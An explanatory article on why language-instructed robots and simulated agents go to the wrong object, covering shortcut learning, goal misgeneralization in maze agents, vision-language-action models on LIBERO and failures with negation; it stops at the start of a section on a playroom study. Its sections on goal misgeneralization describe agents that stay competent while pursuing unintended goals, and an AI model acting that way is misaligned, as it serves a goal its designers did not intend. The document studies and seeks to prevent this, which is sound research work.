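# Wrong referents in language-instructed embodied agents

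## What an agent must do to follow "reach the red key"

A language-instructed embodied agent is a robot, or a character in a simulated world, that is given a task in words and carries it out by moving. The instruction usually names an object. The object in the scene that the words pick out is their *referent*. An agent can move skilfully and still go to the wrong object. Researchers have recorded this error in video-game mazes, in simulated rooms and with robot arms.

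In a room with a red key, a blue key and a red ball, an agent told to "reach the red key" must use both "red" and "key" to identify its target, since two of the objects are red and two are keys. *BabyAI* (2018) introduced similar rooms for research, in a simulated grid world of coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. At every step, the agent receives a line of text and the 7-by-7 patch of cells in front of it. In one simple level, used in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (2022), the text might be "go to a red box", and the agent has to walk there past other objects and signal that it has arrived.

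Reaching the red key takes six steps:

1. Parse the phrase. "Reach" gives the action, "key" the kind of object, and "red" narrows the kind down.
2. Perceive colours and shapes. BabyAI makes this nearly free, because its grid hands the agent one number for colour and a separate number for shape in each cell. A camera delivers only pixels.
3. Bind the properties to objects. *Attribute binding* means keeping track of which property belongs to which object. A bare inventory of the room ("red, blue, key, ball") fits equally well a room with a blue key, a red ball and no red key at all.
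4. Select the referent, the one object that is both red and a key.
5. Let that selection steer the movement. An agent may hold the right choice somewhere in its network and still move on some other basis.
6. Carry the movement out. For a robot arm this includes a path that misses the ball and a grip that holds.

An agent that stops at the red ball may have dropped the word "key" in parsing, misjudged the ball's shape, matched "key" to the wrong red object, or chosen the key but moved to the ball out of habit. The final position looks the same in every case. A failed grasp is easier to distinguish if the experimenter scores it separately from reaching. The *reach rate* does this by measuring the share of trials in which the agent goes to the named object, whether or not it completes the task. Studies measure it differently. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*,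 count a trial when the gripper touches the named object. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, give credit for attempting the right target even if the grasp then fails.

The task requires all six steps, but a designer need not build a separate part for each. A *modular pipeline* has separate parts, such as a language parser, an object detector, a planner and a controller, so an engineer can see which object the detector passed on. A policy is whatever maps observations to actions, and an *end-to-end policy* does this with a single trained network that takes in images and words. It has no separate object choice that an engineer can inspect. To look inside the network, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information, such as the red key's position, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but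 not that the network uses it to move the arm.

*Grounding* is the connection between a word and what the agent perceives that lets the agent use the word to select the right object. The term has a history in philosophy. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) recount Stevan Harnad's version of the problem, in which a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The requirement for a robot is more modest and easier to check, since it only has to match "red key" to the red key in the room it is in now. An instruction is *misgrounded* when the agent connects the words to the wrong object, feature or place.

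Finishing the task is weak evidence that the agent has grounded the instruction. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, a survey of 105 papers on embodied agents, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that better perception or broader robot data can raise the success rate without changing what the words contribute. They add that a readable intermediate output, such as a written plan, may be wrong or go unused when the robot acts.

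An agent that grounds each word separately should be able to follow new combinations of those words. In one test from *RoboFollow*, the training instructions contain "red" and "cube" but never "red cube", and the test asks for the red cube. Handling new combinations of familiar words and features correctly is called *systematic generalization*. An agent that has tied each whole phrase to one familiar movement has no separate word meanings to combine.

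### Rules that agree in training

Suppose an agent is trained in two rooms, each with a red key in the left corner and a blue ball in the right corner. The instruction is always "reach the red key" in the room with the grey floor and "reach the blue ball" in the room with the green floor. The agent learns to reach the correct object every time. At least five rules could explain its success, and the table shows where each would lead the agent in four altered versions of the grey room. If two objects fit a rule, the agent goes to the nearer one. Errors are in bold.

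| Rule the agent has learned | Training rooms | Red ball added close by; "reach the red key" | Blue key added close by; "reach the red key" | Key and ball exchange corners; "reach the red key" | Nothing moved; "reach the blue ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object that fits both words (intended) | correct | red key | red key | red key | blue ball |
| "Red key" means go to red things; "blue ball", to blue things | correct | **red ball** | red key | red key | blue ball |
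| "Red key" means go to keys; "blue ball", to balls | correct | red key | **blue key** | red key | blue ball |
| "Red key" means go to the left corner; "blue ball", to the right | correct | red key | red key | **blue ball** | blue ball |
| Do what this room usually calls for | correct | red key | red key | red key | **red key** |

Each alteration detects only one wrong rule, so passing a single test gives little evidence of which rule an agent has learned. The last row also assumes that the agent's habit is tied to the key itself. If the agent had instead learned "in the grey room, move left", it would also fail when the key and ball exchange corners. A real network can also combine these rules, relying on colour in one room and position in another.

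All the rules except the intended one are *shortcuts*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. Their toy example has the same structure as the table. A network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, but the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always appear in the other two corners. Shape, size and location each sort the training pictures correctly, so the network cannot determine from those pictures which one the experimenter intended. A standard test cannot distinguish between these rules either, because its new pictures follow the same arrangement.

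Two of the shortcuts in the table come up often enough in robot research to need names. An agent takes a *scene shortcut* when it does the task that usually went with the scene, whatever the instruction says. It takes an *instruction shortcut* when it goes to where the named object stood in training, wherever the object is now. An *instruction swap* exposes the scene shortcut by keeping the scene fixed and changing the instruction to name a different object in it. A *position swap* exposes the instruction shortcut by keeping the instruction fixed and moving the named object, usually by exchanging it with another.

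### A wrong goal or a lost ability

Agents fail in new situations in two broad ways. In *capability misgeneralization*, the agent loses the competence it had in training and spins, stalls or bumps into walls. In *goal misgeneralization*, it stays competent but pursues something other than what was intended. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both in *Goal Misgeneralization* with one agent, which has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do this by following an expert partner. When they turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still moves competently but follows that partner and keeps losing points.

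A wrong referent resembles the second kind in that the agent moves competently, travelling straight to the red ball and stopping there. But competence also includes seeing, and the agent may not see correctly. The same ambiguity arises in the best-known example, an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a failure of goals, but when introducing the idea they write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in its new position, which sounds like a failure of perception.

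When instructions are given in words, it is harder to tell whether an agent pursued the wrong goal or pursued the right goal but misidentified the object. Training was supposed to give the coin agent a single goal. An agent told to reach the red key gets its goal from the instruction each time, and the same network has to process that instruction and find the key. If the agent goes to the ball, either error could be the cause.

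### Vision-language-action models

Most of the recent evidence on that question comes from one kind of end-to-end policy, the *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text that can, for instance, answer questions about a photograph. They then fine-tune it on robot demonstrations, typically recordings of a person steering the robot through a task, each paired with a written instruction. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, which represented robot movements as text tokens so that the model could produce them as it produced words. Developers hoped that web knowledge would carry over, so that a model that had learned about keys from the web would not need a robot demonstration for every key.

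In the notation Kadam and Parsa use, lightly rearranged, the policy is

$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}],$$

where $I_t$ is the current camera images, $\ell_t$ the instruction, $q_t$ the robot's own joint and gripper state, and $A_t$ a short run of the next $H$ movements. An action component turns the model's internal features into those movements. OpenVLA-OFT, a model that recurs in the later cases, predicts the numbers directly. Two others, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, use *flow matching*: the component begins with random noise and shifts it, in small steps, towards a usable movement.

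Training is mostly imitation. At each moment of a demonstration, the training program compares only the network's movement with the person's, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. If the person reached left every time the instruction mentioned the red key, then "go to red things", "go to keys" and "go to the left corner" all produce the same movement and error score as the intended rule, so imitation doesn't favor the intended rule over the others.

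The pretrained model might supply one, because it has already learned something about what "red" and "key" look like. How much of this learning survives is uncertain. Kadam and Parsa note that attaching an untrained action component can damage what the vision-language model had learned about meanings, and that some designers now block the component's training signal from reaching the rest of the network for this reason. Fang and colleagues also point to an imbalance in the input, where an instruction takes up a few dozen tokens and the images take up hundreds or thousands.

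### LIBERO

VLAs are usually tested on LIBERO, a simulated robot arm with household objects to pick up, put down, open or switch on. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built it to study robots that learn one task after another. For each of its 130 tasks, they took an instruction from a template, chose a matching scene, and wrote the goal as a logical condition such as On(A, B) or In(A, B). A trial succeeds when the condition holds. People supplied 50 demonstrations of each task by remote control.

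VLA researchers normally use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten, which *DIVA* (2026) describes:

- LIBERO-Spatial: every task puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and only their position relative to other objects says which one.
- LIBERO-Object: each task moves a different item. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) lists instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", with butter or chocolate pudding in other tasks.
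- LIBERO-Goal: the objects and their layout stay fixed and the task changes, from "turn on the stove" to "put the wine bottle on the rack".
- LIBERO-Long: longer tasks with several stages.

In three of these suites a policy could usually work out the task without reading a word. Guo, Xie and colleagues put a number on this, which they call scene entropy: the uncertainty about the task, in bits, that remains once one has seen the starting scene. With equal numbers of demonstrations per task it is

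$$H = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K} \log_2 K_s,$$

where $K_s$ is the number of tasks that share starting scene $s$ and $K$ is the total. Spatial and Object come out at 0 bits, because each starting scene belongs to one task. Long comes out at 0.2, because just two of its ten tasks share a scene. Only in Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same scene, do the words have real work to do, and the figure there is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a single video frame. It has little trouble with LIBERO, though some of the frames come from mid-task, when the arm's position may already give the answer away.

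A policy can also identify the task from the instruction, which allows the other shortcut. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two policies. The first, $\pi(a \mid g(s, r(\ell)))$, finds the referent in the current scene and acts on it. Here $r(\ell)$ is the referent of instruction $\ell$, and $g$ locates it in scene $s$. The second, $\pi(a \mid k(\ell))$, uses the instruction to retrieve stored behavior, where $k(\ell)$ is the most similar instruction from training. Both policies fit LIBERO's demonstrations because all the demonstrations of any one instruction follow much the same path. This is also true in Goal, where a policy has to distinguish ten instructions but never has to find an object that has moved.

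The standard LIBERO test cannot distinguish these policies because it reuses the training tasks and layouts, and scores on it are now near the maximum (97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT). Changing the test helps only if the change requires a different movement, and Chen and colleagues classify changes by this criterion. A policy that has memorised a movement will still pass when an instruction is reworded or an object is repainted, because the movement remains correct, but an instruction swap or a position swap makes that movement wrong.

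Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO are trained on ten tasks per suite, or forty at most, with little variation within each task. Their errors are good evidence of how a policy can fail after narrow training, but weaker evidence of how a robot would behave if its demonstrations had included the same instruction in many different layouts.

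## A maze agent that chose colour over shape

A target can be ambiguous before anyone describes it. The coin agent mentioned earlier confused an object with its usual location. In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues varied the target's location so that the agent could not rely on it, then tested whether the agent had learned the target's colour or its shape.

The agent, drawn as a mouse, navigated a maze that it saw as a small image. It learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), and the only reward came from reaching a yellow diagonal line. At test time, each maze instead held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there).

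Every rewarded object in training was both yellow and a line, so "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" earned the same reward. Choosing colour was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, and Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only on that condition. They expect agents to learn whichever rule is easier. Colour looks easier here, since a single pixel has a colour but no shape.

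### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, went back to the original code and found that the game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, 25 squares on a side, each square is then two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When an object survived, it was one to four coloured pixels, too few to show much shape. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

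So in about half the trials the agent had no choice between colour and shape, because the red line wasn't in its image. That alone probably doesn't explain the 89%. An agent with no preference would go to whichever object it could see and pick at random when it saw both or neither. It would reach the gem in about 65% of mazes, only because gems vanish from the image less often than lines. An agent that takes the gem whenever the gem is visible would score between 80% and 90%. The observed figure fits the second agent better, but it is much weaker evidence of a preference than it first appears.

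### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then rebuilt the maze so that both objects were always visible. They fixed its size at 5 by 5 squares and redrew the objects in pure colours. The maze had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Reaching either object ended the episode. Training one agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes.

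The researchers measured competence and preference separately. Competence was the average length of an episode. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, and one that moves at random needs about 96. Preference was the share of test mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. Even an agent with a firm preference doesn't score 100%, because it sometimes steps on the other object along the way. To find out how often, the researchers paired the yellow line with an invisible object, and the agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore counted 80% as a full preference.

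The first 100 agents all learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and, in this case, its training mazes. When offered the red line and the yellow gem, most stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. An online summary of the work, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, describes one agent that reached the gem first 81% of the time, in 4 steps on average. That rate meets the 80% standard for a full preference, so the 2022 result doesn't depend on the vanishing objects.

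Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one, and many of the same 100 agents now went to the line. A preference for yellow would not explain this change, since neither line is yellow. Agent-3016 preferred the green line and Agent-3472 the yellow gem, though both were fully competent and differed only in their seeds, which the agents are named after. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem, and some lost competence.

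### Yellow as red plus green

The explanation begins with how the image is stored. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has no grid of its own and appears as full red plus full green. On a plain black background, the grids contain the following:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
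| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |

An agent can solve every training maze using either the red grid or the green grid alone, for the same reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that each agent settles on one grid arbitrarily, and that this explains much of the apparent preference for colour.

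An agent that uses only the green grid, when offered a red line and a yellow gem, finds only the gem and goes to it. It may have been looking for a line, even though an observer would think it chose colour over shape. When the same agent is offered a green line and a yellow gem, it finds two equally bright objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek hypothesise that the agents that take the green line are of this kind. If so, something other than brightness in that grid must break the tie. The line's shape is the obvious candidate, although the gem's extra red might also deter the agent.

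They tested the idea on 100 new agents, using black backgrounds instead of the textured ones, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three grids. The difference between the red-line and green-line results mostly disappeared, as expected if the textures had biased agents towards one grid. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and this relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents ($R^2 = 0.56$).

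The rest of the variation is harder to explain. Agent-8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both colour and shape. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the target. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization, because the agents had no choice of grid to make. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued each, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain. The line and the gem are equally bright in the red grid, so an agent that had learned the shape should have gone to the line, but many went to the gem.

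"It wanted yellow things" is therefore a poor description of these agents as a group. Some would choose a green line over a yellow gem. Others may have taken the gem because it was the only object their network could detect.

To look for rarer behavior, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. They searched a large set of results for oddities, so some were bound to turn up. Still, each test covered 1,000 mazes, which is too many for a strong preference to be a fluke of the mazes. Even if a developer tests one such agent thoroughly, the next one trained from the same code may choose differently.

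### Shape, location and training history

More recent maze experiments have found the opposite preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one of 12 objects, such as a red cross or a blue diamond, and then offered them all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects. On average, shape affected the agents' choices more than colour did, but the preference depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

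The choices were orderly enough to model. Brown and Young give every colour and every shape a value, add the two to get an object's value $v$, and predict that an agent offered objects A and B will reach A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A} + e^{v_B} + 1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. They calculate the values from the agent's training history, using one set of fitted constants for all 298 agents in the study. The fitted model picks the object that an agent chose more often in about 88% of pairs, leaving out near-ties. It also gives each feature a strength: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and for plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. Whether shape beats colour depends on which shape and which colour.

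Earlier training also affected what agents preferred. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds at the end. When Brown and Young fitted a version of the model using only the last stage of training, its accuracy fell to 77%.

They trained each agent with a single seed, which is a serious limitation given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, and their basic comparison of shape with colour uses only 12 agents. They argue that the many related training histories partly substitute for repeated seeds. That makes the averages more reliable, but not the individual results for the red-cross or red-diamond agent.

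Location causes the same ambiguity. In another of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues put the reward, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few mazes with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough. Suppose the most an agent can earn in any maze is 1, and "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" call for different behavior in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average score, it can produce this agent whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

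Their remedy is to choose training mazes by *regret*, the gap between what the best policy $\pi'$ would earn in a maze $\theta$ and what the current policy $\pi$ earns there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so training keeps returning to those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method rules out goal misgeneralization. In their experiments, existing versions reduced it but did not always prevent it. The method needs mazes that separate the two goals, and a correct reward in each. In the yellow-line experiment, $\alpha$ was zero. To apply the method there, the designer would first have to add yellow gems and red lines to training and decide which to reward, which would itself remove the ambiguity.

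### What an instruction would settle

An agent is goal-conditioned when its input includes its goal, for example as an instruction. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment where the input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no reason the researchers could find. As a partial explanation, they propose *implicit goal conditioning*, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, much as an instruction would. If they are right, an instruction competes with the other influences on an agent's choice of goal and doesn't remove them.

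Suppose the maze agent had received the instruction "reach the yellow line" throughout training. The test maze contains a yellow gem and a red line, so the phrase has no referent there and neither choice would be correct. "Reach the line" would make the red line the correct choice, and "reach the yellow object" would make the gem correct. An instruction can therefore specify which object the designer meant when the reward does not.

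If the agent only ever encountered the word "line" with a yellow line, it could have learned to connect the word to the colour, the shape or both. Psychologists call this the problem of word learning. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual answer, that children have biases which rule out most of the possible meanings. One of them is a shape bias, the assumption that a new word refers to an object's shape.

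In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues gave an agent the same problem in a simulated 3D room. The agent received a one-word instruction and had to bump into the correct object out of two. The made-up word "dax" always went with a black pencil, and the agent never saw black things or pencils in any other context. The researchers then gave it the instruction "dax" with a blue pencil and a black fork. Its choice depended on which other words it had been learning. With eight colour words and no shape words, it favoured the black fork. With eight of each, it still favoured colour, perhaps because colour is directly available in the pixels. It developed a clear shape bias only when it was taught 20 shape words and no colour words.

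Hill and colleagues take this as evidence that such biases come mainly from the training data, whereas Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to the type of image network they used. Both studies used convolutional networks but reached opposite results, so network type can't be the whole explanation.

To teach an agent that "line" refers to a shape of any colour, a designer could use the word for lines of several colours and reward the agent only for reaching them, but the choice of colours would matter. Yellow and green lines both appear in the green grid, so an agent trained on those two could learn the word from that grid alone. Such an agent could not find a red line on a black background, because the line would not appear in the green grid.

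## Simulated-room agents tested on unseen colour and shape pairs

From 2017 onwards, researchers at DeepMind trained agents on words that each applied to many different objects, and most of their early results were encouraging. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues put an agent in a simulated room with two objects and gave it an instruction such as "blue ladder". The agent received first-person images of the room, and it earned a reward for walking to the correct object and a penalty for walking to the wrong one. There were 40 shape words and 13 colour words.

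The agent began with almost no prior knowledge and learned nothing from reward alone, even over millions of episodes. It began to learn words once the researchers added prediction tasks, such as predicting the next image or guessing the instruction from the current image. They then tested it on pairs of words it had never encountered together.

### Holding out a pair

An experimenter holds out "red ladder" by removing red ladders from training but keeping other red things and other ladders. If the agent then finds the red ladder, it can't be recalling a response to that phrase from training.

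Hermann and colleagues trained the agent on all the single words and, according to a figure caption, about 90% of the colour-shape pairs. Their written rule doesn't match that percentage. It excludes pairs containing any of five shapes or four colours, which would remove 205 of the 520 pairs. They may have meant to exclude only pairs that combine one of those shapes with one of those colours, which would remove 20. The second reading is more plausible because in another version of the experiment they trained the agent on pairs alone, and under the first reading that agent would never have encountered the word "red" before the test.

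Both agents learned to follow the new pairs. The one trained only on pairs needed fewer episodes, which the researchers attribute to the extra information in a two-word instruction. They plotted only the best five of 16 training runs for each version, so the results don't show how reliably the method works.

An agent might pass a test on unseen colour and shape pairs by elimination. If the room contains a red ladder, which is new to the agent, and a blue zebra, which is familiar, the agent can match the unfamiliar phrase to the unfamiliar object. Hermann and colleagues prevented this by using held-out pairs for both objects in every test room.

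An agent's score also depends on the distractor, the wrong object in the room. If the room contains a red ladder and a blue zebra, an agent told "red ladder" can ignore either word and still succeed. It needs the word "ladder" only if the distractor is also red, and the word "red" only if the distractor is also a ladder. An agent that ignores shape words succeeds whenever the two objects differ in colour and guesses when they match. With ten colours, ten shapes and randomly chosen distractors, it will be correct about 95% of the time, because few distractors share the target's colour. If half the distractors share the target's colour and the other half share its shape, the same agent scores 75%.

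Hermann and colleagues describe no such rule for their test. If they held out 20 pairs and drew distractors from them at random, an agent that ignored shape words would have scored about 89%. A high score is therefore only modest evidence that the agent used both words.

### Colour words and shape words inside the agent

In the "dax" experiment, the agent had to guess whether a word meant a colour or a shape. Hill and colleagues also looked at how their agent processed words whose meaning was clear. They added a component that weighted the layers of the image network according to the instruction, then measured the weights. Colour words gave more weight to the early layers, which stay close to the pixels, and shape words gave more to the later ones. This fits their explanation that colour is easier for such a network to pick up.

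They suggest that a learned bias can also be useful. As an agent specialises in shapes or colours, it has fewer plausible meanings to consider for a new word and learns the word faster. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) supports this idea. Its simple image networks acquired a shape bias from relatively few categories and examples, and the growth of the bias was closely linked to the growth of their vocabulary. Such a bias should matter less for a word like "ladder" in the DeepMind rooms, because the agent encountered ladders in many colours.

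### The same agent in a grid and a room

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) later used stricter distractors and tried to find out what made generalization succeed. They used one simple design throughout. A convolutional network processes the image, and an LSTM, a network that takes in a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, processes the words. A second LSTM receives the combined outputs and retains information over time. From this memory, one layer computes the probability of each action and another estimates future reward. The agent learned by reinforcement and had no special component for representing objects or combining word meanings, although many researchers argued at the time that neural networks needed one to generalize systematically.

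For the colour-shape test, Hill and colleagues chose ten colours and ten shapes and held out four of the 100 pairs: a red hat, a green hat, a red ice lolly and a green ice lolly. During training, the agent saw red and green objects in the other eight shapes, and hats and ice lollies in the other eight colours. The distractor shared either the target's colour or its shape. Hill and colleagues trained five agents in a 3D room and five in a flat grid seen from above.

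They also tested whether agents could apply a learned action to objects they hadn't practised it on. In one 3D experiment, an agent learned to find 43 objects but to lift only 31 of them. It then lifted the other 12 on request with almost perfect accuracy. In another, an agent learned to lift about 30 objects and to put about 20 of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining ten in the correct place more than 90% of the time. To compare the 3D room with the grid, they made this second task harder: the agent practised putting only three objects on the bed and was tested on seven others it had only learned to lift.

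| Task | World | Accuracy on training instructions | Accuracy on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a colour-shape pair | Grid, fixed view | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Go to a colour-shape pair | 3D room | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Put an object on the bed | Grid, fixed view | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Put an object on the bed | Grid, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Put an object on the bed | 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

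On the colour-shape test, the difference between the two worlds was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Both scores are well above the 75% an agent could get by using only one word, assuming the two kinds of distractor were equally common. These agents had therefore learned to combine colour and shape, at least for the four pairs in the test.

The agents did much worse on the putting task, even though they were almost perfect in training. In the grid, the agent sometimes put the wrong object on the bed and sometimes ran out of time without doing anything decisive. Only the first failure is a clear case of a wrong referent. The second looks more like capability misgeneralization, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

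### Why a first-person view and varied images might help

In the fixed view, the agent's place in the image changes whenever it moves, so a bed two squares to its right looks different from each position in the room. When the view is centred on the agent, that bed always appears two squares right of the middle of the image, so what the agent learns in one part of the room applies in the others. Hill and colleagues argue that this helps the agent divide its experience into pieces it can reuse. Centring the view raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60, closing most of the gap between the grid and the 3D room.

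Two more experiments tested other explanations for why the centred view helped. That view hid parts of the room, which might have forced the agent to develop a better memory. But with a larger view that always showed the whole room, accuracy was 0.64, so hiding parts of the room wasn't what helped. In the fixed view, a carried object covered the agent, but making the agent visible behind the object didn't improve accuracy.

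An agent that moves around a room also sees each object from many distances and angles. To test whether this mattered, Hill and colleagues trained a classifier on the colour-shape task, using nearly the same network as the agent's. The classifier received only the first image of each episode and answered "left" or "right". It scored 0.80 on the held-out pairs, while the agent that could move scored 1.00. Hill and colleagues compare the extra views to data augmentation, in which a network is trained on altered copies of its images.

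The comparison is imperfect because the classifier also saw the objects from further away and learned by a different method. It scored only 0.95 on its training pairs. But its score fell by 15 points to 0.80 on new pairs, while the agent's didn't fall at all, so the classifier's poorer view is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A classifier using only one word could also score not far below 0.80.

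The words may have contributed less than one would expect. In another grid experiment, one agent was told which kind of object to collect, and a second had to find out by collecting one and seeing whether it earned a reward. The researchers trained both on half the colour-shape combinations and tested them on the other half. Once they excluded episodes that began with a wrong choice, both agents scored well above chance on the new combinations. The second agent had never received an instruction, so language can't be the only source of this ability.

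### "Not a box"

The same agents did much worse with the word "not". Hill and colleagues put two objects in a room and gave the agent either a positive instruction ("find a box") or a negative one (find something that is "not a box"), which refers to the other object. The agent learned positive instructions for every object but negative ones for only some. The researchers then tested it on negative instructions with eight words it had never encountered after "not".

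An agent that had learned "not" with six words was correct on 40% of the new instructions, which is worse than guessing. With 40 training words the score rose to 60%, and with 100 to 78%.

An agent could do worse than chance if it memorised the negated phrases from training. Suppose the six words negated in training include "book" and "bottle" but not "teddy". The agent could learn to go to whatever object the instruction names, unless the instruction is "not a book", "not a bottle" or one of the other four memorised phrases, in which case it goes to the other object. This rule earns full reward in training, but it is *non-compositional* because the agent treats "not a book" as a single unit and has no separate meaning for "not". None of the six exceptions covers "not a teddy", so the agent does what every training instruction containing "teddy" rewarded, which is to recognise the teddy and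 go to it.

Hill and colleagues suspect a slightly different cause, that the agent learned to read "not a book" as "one of the other objects I learned to negate". This alone would leave the agent guessing in a room with a teddy and a cushion, since neither object is in that group. A score below 50% seems to require that the agent was also drawn to the object named in the instruction. An agent that followed the six-exception rule perfectly would score zero, so the real agent probably did something in between.

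With 100 words, memorising every exception is harder and a general meaning for "not" is more useful. But the set of 100 consisted largely of objects that weren't in the smaller sets, many of them furniture, so the number of words may not be the only cause of the improvement. Even with 100 words, the agent failed on more than a fifth of the new instructions.

Recent robot policies show the same weakness in a more extreme form. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on demonstrations with only positive instructions. In simulation, it completed 93% of tasks with positive instructions but 2.6% with negative ones, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". On a real arm, the figures were 92% and 12%. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the task and respected the exclusion, so not every failure was a movement to the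 forbidden object. But the policy could carry out the movements when given positive instructions, so a general loss of skill is unlikely to explain the failures.

Adding demonstrations of negative instructions raised the simulated score to 89%. A second method, which used no new demonstrations and trained only small added layers in the network, reached 88%. Both methods, however, trained the policy on the same 13 negative instructions used in the test. The results therefore show that a policy can learn to follow those instructions, but not that it would understand "except the cake" after learning "except the chips", the kind of generalization Hill and colleagues tested. The original failure also came after fine-tuning on a narrow set of 25 positive tasks, so it may not apply to policies with more varied training.

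Some of the weakness may come from the vision-language models underlying these policies. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that such models often performed at chance when a description included a negation. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, tested 20 models on two-choice questions about images and found a large drop in performance when they negated the questions. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose.

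### The orange duck

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group ran a hold-out test in a much less controlled setting. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the group built a simulated playroom of toys and furniture and recorded more than 600,000 episodes in which one person gave another an instruction or asked a question. Participants chose their own wording and produced about 320,000 different utterances. The group trained agents to imitate the participants.

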